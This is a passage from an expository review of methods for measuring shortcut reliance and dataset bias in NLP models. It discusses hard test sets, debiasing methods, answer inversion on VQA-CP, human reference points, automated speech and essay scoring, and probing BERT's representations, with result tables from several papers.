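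Success on one hard test does not imply success on another. Liu and colleagues used the bias-only ensemble to debias BERT against word overlap, which raised its score on HANS from 63.8 to 71.0 percent but lowered its score on the hard set based on word patterns in the hypothesis from 73.9 to 70.1. When they debiased against sentence length by reweighting, the score on HANS fell to 56.9. A hard test provides evidence about the cue it targets, so a user concerned about several cues needs several tests.

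### Training on biased examples only

Another proposal, from *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023), is to train models on a dataset's biased examples and test them on the "anti-biased" ones, where the biased cue is misleading. Biased examples are commonly filtered out of datasets, but Reif and Schwartz argue that filtering never removes every cue, because models can use very subtle ones. The remaining cues are in both the training and the test data, which makes it difficult to see how a model deals with them. A filtered dataset can thus make a model look more robust than it is.

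They tried three ways of dividing the data. Dataset cartography averages the probability a model gives the correct label over the course of training, and counts the examples with the lowest averages as anti-biased. The partial-input method does the same with a model that sees only the hypothesis, or only the first of two questions. The minority method groups examples that a trained model represents similarly into ten clusters, and counts an example as anti-biased if its label is in the minority within its cluster. The biased training sets contain 79 to 87 percent of the original examples.

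These are their accuracies for RoBERTa-large, a stronger variant of BERT. WANLI and ANLI are NLI datasets designed to include fewer biased examples.

| Dataset | Partial-input test, full training data | Partial-input test, biased training data | Minority test, full training data | Minority test, biased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79.7 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| QQP | 78.6 | 60.3 | 73.5 | 31.3 |
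| WANLI | 59.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 | 25.8 |
| ANLI | 34.9 | 16.0 | 44.3 | 12.3 |

Smaller training sets don't explain the drops, since random training sets of the same size gave scores within 2 points of those from the full data. On the ordinary MNLI test, the model trained on biased examples still scored 88.4 percent, compared with 90.4 for the model trained on the full data. The 31.3 percent score on QQP is below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two labels, so that model must be following a misleading regularity.

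Ordinary hard sets may contain examples that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue. This design avoids that problem because the test examples stay the same and only the training data changes, so the examples' difficulty can't explain the drop in accuracy. The same change in training makes HANS much harder. When Reif and Schwartz trained RoBERTa-large on the part of MNLI classified as biased by the minority method, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs fell from 56.5 to 2.9 percent.

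Debiasing helped little in their tests. On the MNLI minority test, a reweighting method raised accuracy from 50.5 to 50.7 percent, and training on the examples where the model's predictions wavered most raised it to 51.4. The gains on QQP were under 2 points. By contrast, putting a fifth of the anti-biased examples back into the training data recovered about half of the loss. The successes in the previous table seem to have depended on having enough counterexamples in the training data.

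But the design tests a training method, not a finished model. It can show that RoBERTa-large picks up a cue when nearly every example supports it, which is a harsher condition than ordinary MNLI. It doesn't measure how much a model already trained on other data relies on the cue.

### Scoring well by inverting the training answers

A model can also score higher on examples where a cue fails by using the cue in reverse. Clark and colleagues saw this after planting two tokens in each hypothesis. The token at the start usually indicated the label, and the token at the end showed whether the first was reliable. At test time they drew the first token at random, so an unbiased model would have given the indicated label an average probability of about 33 percent. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the model they had trained in the simple ensemble gave that label only 22.5 percent,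 because it had learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution. Its accuracy with random tokens was still 71.85 percent, compared with 63.23 percent after ordinary training.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that much of the progress on VQA-CP came from inversion of this kind. In VQA-CP, all questions with the same opening words and the same answer are on one side of the split, so an answer that is common in training tends to be rare in the test, and vice versa. Suppose that 90 percent of the training answers to "Is there a" questions are "yes" and 10 percent are "no", and the test has the opposite proportions. Someone who knows this can answer "no" every time and score 90 percent without looking at an image.

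Teney and colleagues built three simple methods. The first picks answers at random, with probability inversely proportional to their frequency in training. The second takes an ordinary trained network and excludes its top answer. The third, which is closer to published debiasing methods, pairs training questions with random images and penalizes the network for giving the correct answer a high score on those pairs. They measured accuracy on the VQA-CP test and on 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training data.

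| Method | Held-out training data, yes/no questions | VQA-CP test, yes/no | VQA-CP test, numbers | VQA-CP test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.45 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Random answers, inverted | 55.36 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Top answer forbidden | 44.12 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Random-image penalty, strong | 64.22 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | – | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

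Random answers thus beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. The strong random-image penalty reached 55.37 percent overall, compared with 52.01 percent for the learned mixin, but it hardly helped with "other" questions, where a guess is unlikely to be right. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on "other" questions to 45.99 percent and reduced accuracy modestly on the held-out data. Teney and colleagues consider this a real improvement.

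Two common practices made the problem hard to notice. Many researchers chose their settings on the VQA-CP test itself, which favours settings that invert the answers, even unintentionally. They also checked performance on ordinary data by retraining the model on the original dataset, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and inversion does little harm. After retraining, the strong random-image penalty appears to reduce accuracy by only 2.7 points, but without retraining, the model loses 10.5 points on the held-out data.

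Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training examples and shifted test data. They also advise researchers to focus on "other" questions, tune baselines as carefully as new methods, average small differences over several runs, and show that a penalty's effect grows with its strength. For future benchmarks, they suggest several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift, and altered copies of examples to check whether the model's answer changes when it should.

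The gap would also have revealed the inversion, because the inverted random answers score 27.9 points lower on held-out yes/no questions than on the VQA-CP test, while a model that ignores the cue should score about the same on both. Inversion helps less on the hard set of SNLI. Taking the hypothesis-only classifier's answer and picking one of the other two labels at random gets 50 percent there and about 17 percent on the full test. Models that reach 80 percent on the hard set must be doing something else as well, though a model that gives two labels similar probabilities can still gain accuracy by avoiding the one the cue suggests.

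### Question answering models and their shortcuts

Other researchers use existing datasets as hard tests, expecting a model that relies on shortcuts to do badly on unfamiliar data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this expectation in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* for models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. They compared ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face.

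They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and then by reliance on five known shortcuts. For example, a model may pick an answer close to words from the question, or answer a "who" question with the first name in the passage. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation set into examples the shortcut can solve and examples it can't, and computed the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They took this measure from Mikula and colleagues.

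They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the last column of the table, they ran a separate experiment, training RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measuring its average drop over the shortcuts on SQuAD.

| Dataset | τ with average shortcut reliance | Average drop after training on it (percent) |
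|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (the ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

A τ of 0.81 means the two rankings agree on about nine pairs of models in ten. At 0.09 they agree on little more than half, about what chance would give. T5-large ranks first on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, but its average drop on the shortcuts is 4.65 percent, compared with 3.61 percent for ELECTRA-large. Choosing a model by ordinary SQuAD accuracy would have worked better on this count than choosing by either test, because ELECTRA-large ties for first place on SQuAD.

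One reason an unfamiliar dataset can be a worse test than the familiar one is that the two may share shortcuts. For example, one model might be right on 90 percent of the examples where a shortcut works and 50 percent of the rest, while a model that relies on the shortcut less is right on 80 and 70 percent. On a dataset where the shortcut works for 80 percent of the examples, the first scores 82 and the second 78. Where it works for only 40 percent, they score 66 and 74. The more reliant model scores higher whenever the shortcut works for more than two thirds of the examples, even if the data is new. The last column of the table shows that the datasets do share shortcuts, since training on TriviaQA or SearchQA produces about five times as much reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts as training on SQuAD.

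This can't be the whole explanation, because models learn the shortcuts nearly as strongly from TriviaQA as from SearchQA, yet accuracy on TriviaQA ranks the models best. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between the two columns. They suspect that format matters too, since SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references. A model's score may largely reflect how well it handles these.

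The differences at the top of the table are also small. Ten models make 45 pairs, so TriviaQA's advantage over the ordinary test amounts to two or three pairs. TriviaQA's high τ mostly reflects one shortcut, closeness to the question's words, where τ is 0.78; for the other four shortcuts it is between 0.29 and 0.42. The drop in accuracy on SQuAD is also a comparison between easy and hard examples, so the study measures how far two behavioural tests agree but can't determine which of them is right.

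### When standard and hard accuracy rise together

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them. Testing this model on new photographs from a different country can't reveal the problem if the cows in them also stand on grass.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think that many benchmarks have this flaw. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher accuracy on the standard test also have higher accuracy on the OOD test. If a cue helped on the standard test and did enough harm on the OOD test, models that relied on it more would do better on the first and worse on the second, and the pattern should disappear. In a later version of the paper, they derive necessary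 and sufficient conditions for a test to reveal reliance on a cue, and report that most leading OOD datasets still show the pattern. In an earlier statement of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition is that the cue's relation to the label reverses in the OOD data, or at least becomes much weaker.

A dataset that fails as a whole may still contain a useful test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD sets for subsets where models with higher standard accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. They found coherent subsets of this kind, sometimes containing more than half of the whole set. The result is interesting because of the subsets' size and coherence, since any sufficiently large test set will contain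 some examples that behave this way by chance.

Still, accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a test lacks misleading cues. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a cue for the object to recognize. When the training labels were correct, models that did better on the standard test also did better on a test where region no longer predicted the object. This relation reversed only when the researchers added a lot of label noise and trained the models until they had memorized the noisy labels.

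On the NLI hard sets, accuracy can rise with accuracy on the full test or move against it. Among DAM, ESIM and DIIN, accuracy on SNLI's hard set rises with accuracy on the full test. Liu and colleagues trained ten models on MNLI, and from InferSent to RoBERTa-large, MNLI accuracy rose from 70.5 to 89.9 percent and SNLI hard accuracy from 52.1 to 80.0. But when the architecture stays the same and only the strength of debiasing changes, hard and full-test accuracy can move in opposite directions. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found this when they increased the exponent in debiased focal loss. A difference in hard accuracy between two versions of InferSent is therefore better evidence about reliance on the cue than a difference between InferSent and RoBERTa, which probably comes mostly from general ability.

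### Performance as a separate quantity

A defender of hard tests can accept all of this and give up the claim that they measure reliance. What a well-chosen hard test measures is performance under stated conditions, and for many users that is the quantity that matters. If a share *s* of a user's examples are hard, the expected accuracy is

*s* × hard-set accuracy + (1 − *s*) × easy-set accuracy

provided that the model does as well on the user's easy and hard examples as on those in the test. In SNLI, *s* is 0.33, and with that mixture ordinary training is best for both InferSent and BERT. If the hypothesis carried no information about the label, the hypothesis-only classifier would be right a third of the time, and *s* would be about 0.67. The expected accuracies for BERT, calculated from the published scores, would then be 85.5 percent with ordinary training, 86.1 with the product of experts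 and 86.3 with debiased focal loss. The product of experts overtakes ordinary training when 47 percent of the examples are hard.

For InferSent that point comes later, at 63 percent. If two thirds of the examples were hard, the cue would be no help, and ordinary training would give 76.6 percent accuracy and the product of experts 77.0 percent. The model trained with debiased focal loss would get only 73.3 percent, although its gap is almost zero.

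## The case that each value needs a reference point

An unbiased model can still have a nonzero gap or correlation. Some test labels are wrong, and some examples are difficult for both people and models. If the hard set has more of both, even a model that reasons perfectly will do worse there. On this view, a value of Δ or ρ means little unless we know what value an unbiased model would have on the same test.

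For example, suppose easy pairs make up 70 percent of a test, and 2 percent of the easy labels and 10 percent of the hard labels are wrong. A perfect reasoner is marked wrong only on the mislabeled pairs, so it scores 98 percent on the easy set, 90 percent on the hard set and 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 90 = 95.6 percent on the full test. The gap between its full-test and hard-set scores is therefore 5.6 points, although it doesn't rely on the cue at all. The correlation between its right-or-wrong outcomes and those of the bias-only model is 0.18, twice the value for the fine-tuned generative BART model on SNLI.

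Wrong labels tend to collect in the hard set because it consists of the pairs whose labels the hypothesis-only classifier fails to predict. Suppose a worker labels the couch pair "neutral" by mistake. The classifier correctly predicts "contradiction", which doesn't match the label, so the pair goes in the hard set. With three labels, a classifier whose predictions are unrelated to the mistakes matches a wrong label about a third of the time. About two thirds of the wrong labels therefore end up in the hard set, which is roughly the split in the example.

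The hard set of SNLI is a third of the test, so under the same assumption each percent of wrong labels adds about one point to a perfect reasoner's gap. The standard T5 model has a gap of 7.8 points and gets 7.2 percent of the test pairs wrong. From the published scores, about 69 percent of its errors are on hard pairs, close to the two thirds expected if every error were due to a wrong label. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain every error, since at least three of five people agreed on each label. But the gap alone doesn't show how much of it comes from wrong labels.

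Asael and colleagues provided reference values for ρ from a model that always gives the same label and one that guesses. Neither has learned the task, whereas a debiased model should have learned a lot about it. If one measures agreement instead, a perfect labeller agrees with the bias-only model as often as the bias-only model is right, which for the fastText classifier on SNLI is 67.0 percent of the time. Lower agreement is therefore an improvement only down to some level above zero. Separately, any two accurate models often agree by chance.

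### Examples that are difficult for people

Easy and hard examples differ in more than the cue. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that easy pairs contain genuine inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Such an inference takes only one step, so the pair should be easier than most even for a model that ignores the cue.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 online workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded signs of low effort such as short working times and copying from the passage. Workers who showed more of these signs wrote questions that were easier for models that use known shortcuts. Those questions also tended to require simpler word matching, which makes them easier for any reader. But they were more often invalid too, and invalid questions lower a good model's score. Invalid questions in the easy set could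 make a perfect reasoner's gap smaller than the natural difference in difficulty suggests, or even negative, so the reference value has to be measured.

The obvious way to get a reference point is to give people the same test. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for test examples that experts had altered slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. They answered at least 100 original examples and their altered versions from each of four datasets, and no one answered examples they had written. On film reviews, people scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the altered versions. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, they scored 95.2 and 88.4. If a model's score drops by 7 points on Quoref, that is about the same as the drop for people, but the same drop on film reviews would need another explanation.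 With samples this small, though, chance could account for a difference of several points.

### Question answering shortcuts, compared with people

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, compare models with people on seven shortcuts. The test data is the validation set of SQuAD. They measure each shortcut as follows:

1. Write a heuristic, which is a short program that computes one attribute of every example, such as the number of words in the correct answer.
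2. Choose a threshold, and use it to split the examples into two segments.
3. Draw 800 examples at random from each segment and compute the share of answers that match exactly. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each segment, find the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these results.
5. Take the distance between the two ranges, from the top of the lower one to the bottom of the higher one.

They call this distance "prediction bias". They tried many thresholds with BERT-Base, the smaller standard version of BERT, and kept the one with the largest distance. For answer length, that threshold is 4 words.

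The measure is much more conservative than a plain difference in accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 88 percent of one segment and 80 percent of the other. With samples of 800, the ranges are roughly 85.7 to 90.3 and 77.2 to 82.8, so the distance between them is about 3 points instead of 8. A difference in accuracy of less than about 5 points gives overlapping ranges and counts as zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the shortcut.

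SQuAD's validation set has answers from three annotators for each question, which provides a human reference without further annotation. Mikula and colleagues treated the annotators as models, scored them against each other, and took the smallest distance. The table gives the distances in points.

| Shortcut | Attribute of each example | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Large | Flan-T5-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
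| Answer length | Words in the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest word from the question | 8.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Keyword similarity | Similarity of question and answer, with more weight on rare words | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Matching names | Names in the passage of the type the question asks for | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | Words that the question and passage have in common | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
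| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before or after the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer position | Which sentence contains the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Matching names and subject position are shortcuts that Mikula and colleagues identified themselves. The others come from earlier work.

The first two rows are the best argument for a reference point. People have an even larger distance than BERT on answer length, probably because it is hard to say exactly where a long answer begins and ends, yet with zero as the target, answer length would look like BERT's worst shortcut. Word distance hardly affects people, so most of BERT's 8.6 points there seem to reflect a shortcut. Flan-T5-Large, which was trained on over 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, has almost the same average distance as people. T0, a similar multi-task model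 that was not trained on SQuAD, has the largest average, at 5.1 points.

The human reference also has problems. Taking the smallest distance among the annotators makes the reference low, so a model can exceed it without relying on a shortcut. The annotators also match each other less often than the best models match the reference answers. On the worse segments, people average 80.4 percent and RoBERTa-Large averages 85.4 percent. A model trained on SQuAD can learn the annotators' conventions about where answers end, but individual annotators differ in their habits. The human values therefore partly measure disagreement about what to mark, which may not reflect how difficult the question is.

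### Higher accuracy on other datasets with more reliance

Mikula and colleagues then debiased BERT-Base against six of the shortcuts, one at a time, with three methods. The first, resampling, repeats examples from the smaller segment until both segments are the same size. The other two are Clark and colleagues' learned mixin and Utama and colleagues' confidence regularization. Mikula and colleagues tested each model on three OOD datasets: AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. The table averages the results over the six shortcuts, and each model's distance is for the shortcut it was debiased against.

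| Training of BERT-Base | Average distance | Average change in OOD score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| Learned mixin | 2.3 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | +2.33 |

The method that reduced the distances most also lowered scores on other datasets the most, and the only method that raised those scores hardly changed the distances. In two cases, reliance and scores on other datasets both rose. When Mikula and colleagues applied confidence regularization to word distance, scores on the three datasets rose by 2.8 points on average, and by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions, but the distance grew from 8.6 to 9.7. For shared words, the scores rose by 1.5 points and the distance by 0.9.

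They suspect that the datasets share shortcuts. To check, they trained RoBERTa-Large on each OOD dataset and measured its distances on SQuAD. Every shortcut the model learned from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one of the other datasets. Training on TriviaQA raised the average distance to 9.0, mostly because of answer length, where the distance was 43.2 points. TriviaQA's answers are mostly short, so this model may just have learned to give short answers. Štefánik and colleagues later studied the same question with more models.

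Answer length also shows how a target of zero can mislead. The learned mixin reduced the distance for answer length from 12.5 to 0.9 points, well below the 13.6 for people. But accuracy on long answers rose by little more than a point, and nearly all of the reduction came from a loss of about 10 points on short ones (calculated from the published figures). The model's score on NaturalQuestions also fell by 19.7 points. Training RoBERTa-Large on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, increased the distance for answer length from 10.9 to 12.4 and reduced the one for word distance from 4.8 to 1.7. The increase for answer length is a setback if the target is zero, but it does no harm when compared with people, since 12.4 is still below 13.6. AdversarialQA is also the only one of the three datasets that reduced every distance that had been above the human level.

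Mikula and colleagues trained each model only once, and they tuned the learned mixin and confidence regularization on word distance alone, so their results are weak evidence about which method is best. They are better evidence that a higher OOD score needn't mean less reliance on the bias, since two counterexamples are enough to show this.

### Words with usual and unusual labels

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, compare accuracy on examples where a word appears with its usual label and examples where the same word appears with an unusual one. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 pairs with another label, so contradiction is its usual label and entailment is an unusual one. A model that has learned this association should be more accurate on the examples with usual labels.

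Serrano and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether the model's errors fall at random on usual and unusual examples. Suppose ten test examples contain a word, eight of them with the usual label, and the model gets only the two unusual ones wrong. There are 45 ways to distribute two errors over ten examples, and only one puts both on the unusual ones, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/45, or about 0.022. To get a single result for a whole dataset, they pool the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. An example that contains several of these words can be usual for one and unusual for another, in which case it goes in both groups.

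RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned three times each on SNLI, QQP and QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The probabilities were at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for SNLI and QQP, and ranged from 0.006 to 0.053 for QNLI.

They then rebalanced the training data to see whether this would remove the bias. They weighted each training example so that each common word would have, as nearly as possible, the same total weight under every label. For SNLI this meant balancing 3,866 words at once. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for SNLI, from 0.042 to 0.012 for QNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 for QQP. On MNLI, which had little of this bias to begin with, the method made it worse.

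| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, original data | RoBERTa-large, rebalanced data | Network without pretraining, original data | Network without pretraining, rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸² | 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 | 10⁻⁶¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶³⁸ | 10⁻⁷⁶² |

The table gives the probabilities to the nearest power of ten, except for the larger ones. Rebalancing weakened the evidence of bias in most cases, but the evidence remained overwhelming for SNLI and QQP. Pretraining can't be the only cause, because recurrent networks trained only on the rebalanced data were biased too. For QQP, the evidence of bias in the recurrent networks was even stronger after rebalancing than before.

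Serrano and colleagues think pairs of adjacent words may carry the bias. In a random sample of 200 such pairs from each dataset, the weights that balanced the labels for single words made the labels for pairs less balanced. For SNLI, the average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model can then still learn the bias from word pairs. Giving rare examples more weight also doesn't add new ones, so a model still sees less variety among them.

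Another possible explanation is that examples with unusual labels are of lower quality. Serrano and colleagues mention "favorite", which usually goes with "neutral" in SNLI because a photograph rarely shows someone's favorite thing. An entailed or contradicted hypothesis with this word is likely to be odd or mislabelled. If so, equal accuracy on both groups is the wrong assumption to test. Suppose a test had 7,000 usual examples, 2 percent of them mislabelled, and 3,000 unusual examples, 10 percent of them mislabelled. A perfect reasoner's result would have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ under that assumption, so the test would wrongly classify it as biased.

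These probabilities also measure the strength of the evidence, which depends on the number of examples, so they don't show how much a model relies on the bias. Comparing two models on the same examples is safer, because their quality is then the same for both models. For RoBERTa-large on QNLI, the evidence of bias was mixed before rebalancing and absent afterwards, so rebalancing may have helped.

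### Response length and scores for spoken English

One can correlate a model's answers with the cue and compare the result with a reference value, the correlation between the labels and the cue. The labels can't provide a reference for the outcome correlation ρ, because a label always matches itself and so never counts as wrong.

*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) uses this comparison for programs that mark learners' spoken English. Better speakers usually say more, so response length is a useful cue, but a learner can exploit it by talking for longer. The paper cites an earlier attempt to trick an automatic essay marker, in which the most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The program gave that essay the highest possible score, and a human reader gave it the lowest.

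They count a marker as using a shortcut if its scores correlate with the cue much more strongly than human scores do. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the responses in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The data comes from Speak & Improve, an online practice platform where human examiners' scores run from 1 to 6. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, marks automatic transcripts, and wav2vec 2.0 marks the sound recording. The large language model Qwen2.5-72B marks the transcripts without training on this task.

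| Marker | Human score | Word count | Different words | Speaking time | Transcription confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.657 |
| ModernBERT | 0.758 | 0.872 | 0.911 | – | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.792 | – | 0.719 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.612 | 0.780 | – | 0.705 | 0.514 |

The last column shows the speech recognition program's average confidence, which is higher for clearer speech. Both trained markers correlate with length far more than the examiners do, but not with transcription confidence. Gao and colleagues conclude that these markers rely too much on length, and suggest that Qwen relies on it less because it could not have learned shortcuts from this data.

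To reduce the reliance, they add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = −(correlation with human scores) + λ × (correlation with the cue)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program must be able to compute the cue, but the cue need not be a separate input to the model. As λ rises from 0 to 0.30, the correlation with length falls steadily, reaching the human level at a λ of about 0.13 for ModernBERT and 0.17 for wav2vec 2.0. Gao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy up to that point as small for ModernBERT and moderate for wav2vec 2.0. Beyond it, accuracy falls more sharply, which they think may be worth accepting where cheating is a serious concern. The correlation with transcription confidence barely changes until λ is large, so the penalty acts mainly on length.

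However, the human correlation may be too low a reference for a trained marker. Suppose a marker makes the best possible prediction of the human score from the transcript. Its errors are then uncorrelated with word count, since otherwise it could use word count to reduce them. The predictions therefore rise with word count as steeply as the human scores do. But they vary less overall, because they leave out whatever the transcript doesn't reveal, such as pronunciation and the examiners' inconsistency. This makes their correlation with word count higher:

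correlation of predictions with the cue = correlation of human scores with the cue / correlation of predictions with human scores

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. For ModernBERT it gives 0.659/0.758, or 0.87, nearly the 0.872 that Gao and colleagues observed. For wav2vec 2.0 and speaking time it gives 0.74, slightly more than the observed 0.705. Both markers thus correlate with length about as much as the best predictor with the same accuracy would.

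The markers may still be unsafe to use, because a marker with no access to pronunciation may use length as a proxy for it, and learners can exploit that by talking for longer. Qwen is as accurate as ModernBERT with a much lower correlation, so this level of accuracy doesn't require such a close relation to length. But the difference between 0.872 and 0.659 doesn't measure how much ModernBERT over-relies on word count, because an ideal marker with the same information could show most of that difference too.

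### Human references can share the bias

The main objection to a human reference is that people may have the same bias as the model. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that human essay scores correlate with length at 0.71, while scores from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, correlate with it at 0.47. They suggest that people confuse length with quality. If they are right, the model is less biased than people, and training it to match them would make it worse. Under Gao and colleagues' criterion, a marker whose scores had a correlation of 0.71 with length would count as having no shortcut.

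A high correlation in human scores isn't proof of bias either. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of language models answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade all the answers against official marking guides. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with score at 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader. But the configurations that generally wrote more did not get higher scores. Lin's explanation is that a complete answer to a question is longer than an incomplete one, and the graders reward completeness. If so, a good grader's scores should correlate with length, and a penalty that removed the correlation would do harm.

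People also disagree with each other, as *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) notes when it uses human ratings as its benchmark. Averaging several people's ratings reduces random disagreement, but it can't remove a preference they all share. The three SQuAD annotators might all tend to pick the answer closer to the question's words when two answers are equally good. A model at the human level would then still have this tendency.

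Biased labels affect the gap in the opposite way. Suppose annotators sometimes follow the cue instead of the premise, so that 12 percent of the easy labels in the opening example are wrong instead of 2. A perfect reasoner now scores 88 percent on the easy set and 90 on the hard set, and its gap is −1.4 points. A model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators scores higher on the easy set and has a larger gap. Biased labels might explain why the generative BART model does 2.36 points better on SNLI's hard pairs than on the full test, but no one has checked the labels for this.

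Checking the labels would not take much work. Careful judges could relabel 300 pairs from each set, though they would have to be less susceptible to the cue than the original annotators. The difference between the shares of wrong labels in the easy and hard sets would then give an estimate of a perfect reasoner's gap. With the error rates of the opening example, that estimate would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a reference of 8 points from zero but not to settle a dispute over 2 or 3 points.

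## The case for looking inside the model or changing the input

A test score shows how many answers a model gets right, but not what those answers depend on. Comparing it with a human score doesn't help, because a person and a model can give the same answer for different reasons. On this view, accuracy on a fixed test can't show that debiasing has removed a bias, however carefully someone chooses the test. Showing this requires either evidence from inside the model or an experiment that changes only the cue in each example.

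*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that researchers often confuse uneven accuracy with dependence on a feature. A face recognition system may be less accurate for one group because the training data included few of its members, which resembles low accuracy on a hard set. A loan system may favour one group because it uses group membership to decide, which resembles reliance on a cue. The review's formal test for dependence can't measure reliance, because it requires a model to give each answer equally often in both groups, and even a perfect predictor doesn't do that on biased data.

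### Reading a bias from a model's representations

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called representations, and its last layer computes the answer from them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train afterwards to predict a property of the input from these numbers, without changing the model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used probes to test whether debiasing removes a bias from the representations or only from the answers.

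Their probes were trained to predict three properties of a sentence pair from BERT's representation of it. The first was whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words, such as "never". The second ("overlap") was whether all the words in the hypothesis occur in the premise, and the third ("subsequence") was whether they occur there in the same order. Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

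They measured how easily the probe learns as well as its accuracy. The probe trains on a growing share of the data and predicts the next portion each time. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave the correct answer, and guessing has a loss of 1 bit per example. Compression is the total loss from guessing divided by the probe's total loss, so a higher value means the property is easier to read. The MNLI overlap data has 18,542 training examples, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits, and 4.9 to about 3,800.

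Mendelson and Belinkov debiased BERT with debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularization. Some of the bias-only models used a list of known cues. Others were weak general models that tend to learn the cues first, either a very small BERT or an ordinary one trained on little data. These are some of their results for MNLI, averaged over five runs. The HANS figures are percent accuracies on the non-entailed pairs of the matching kind.

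| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, small BERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, known cues | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
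| Debiased focal loss, small BERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

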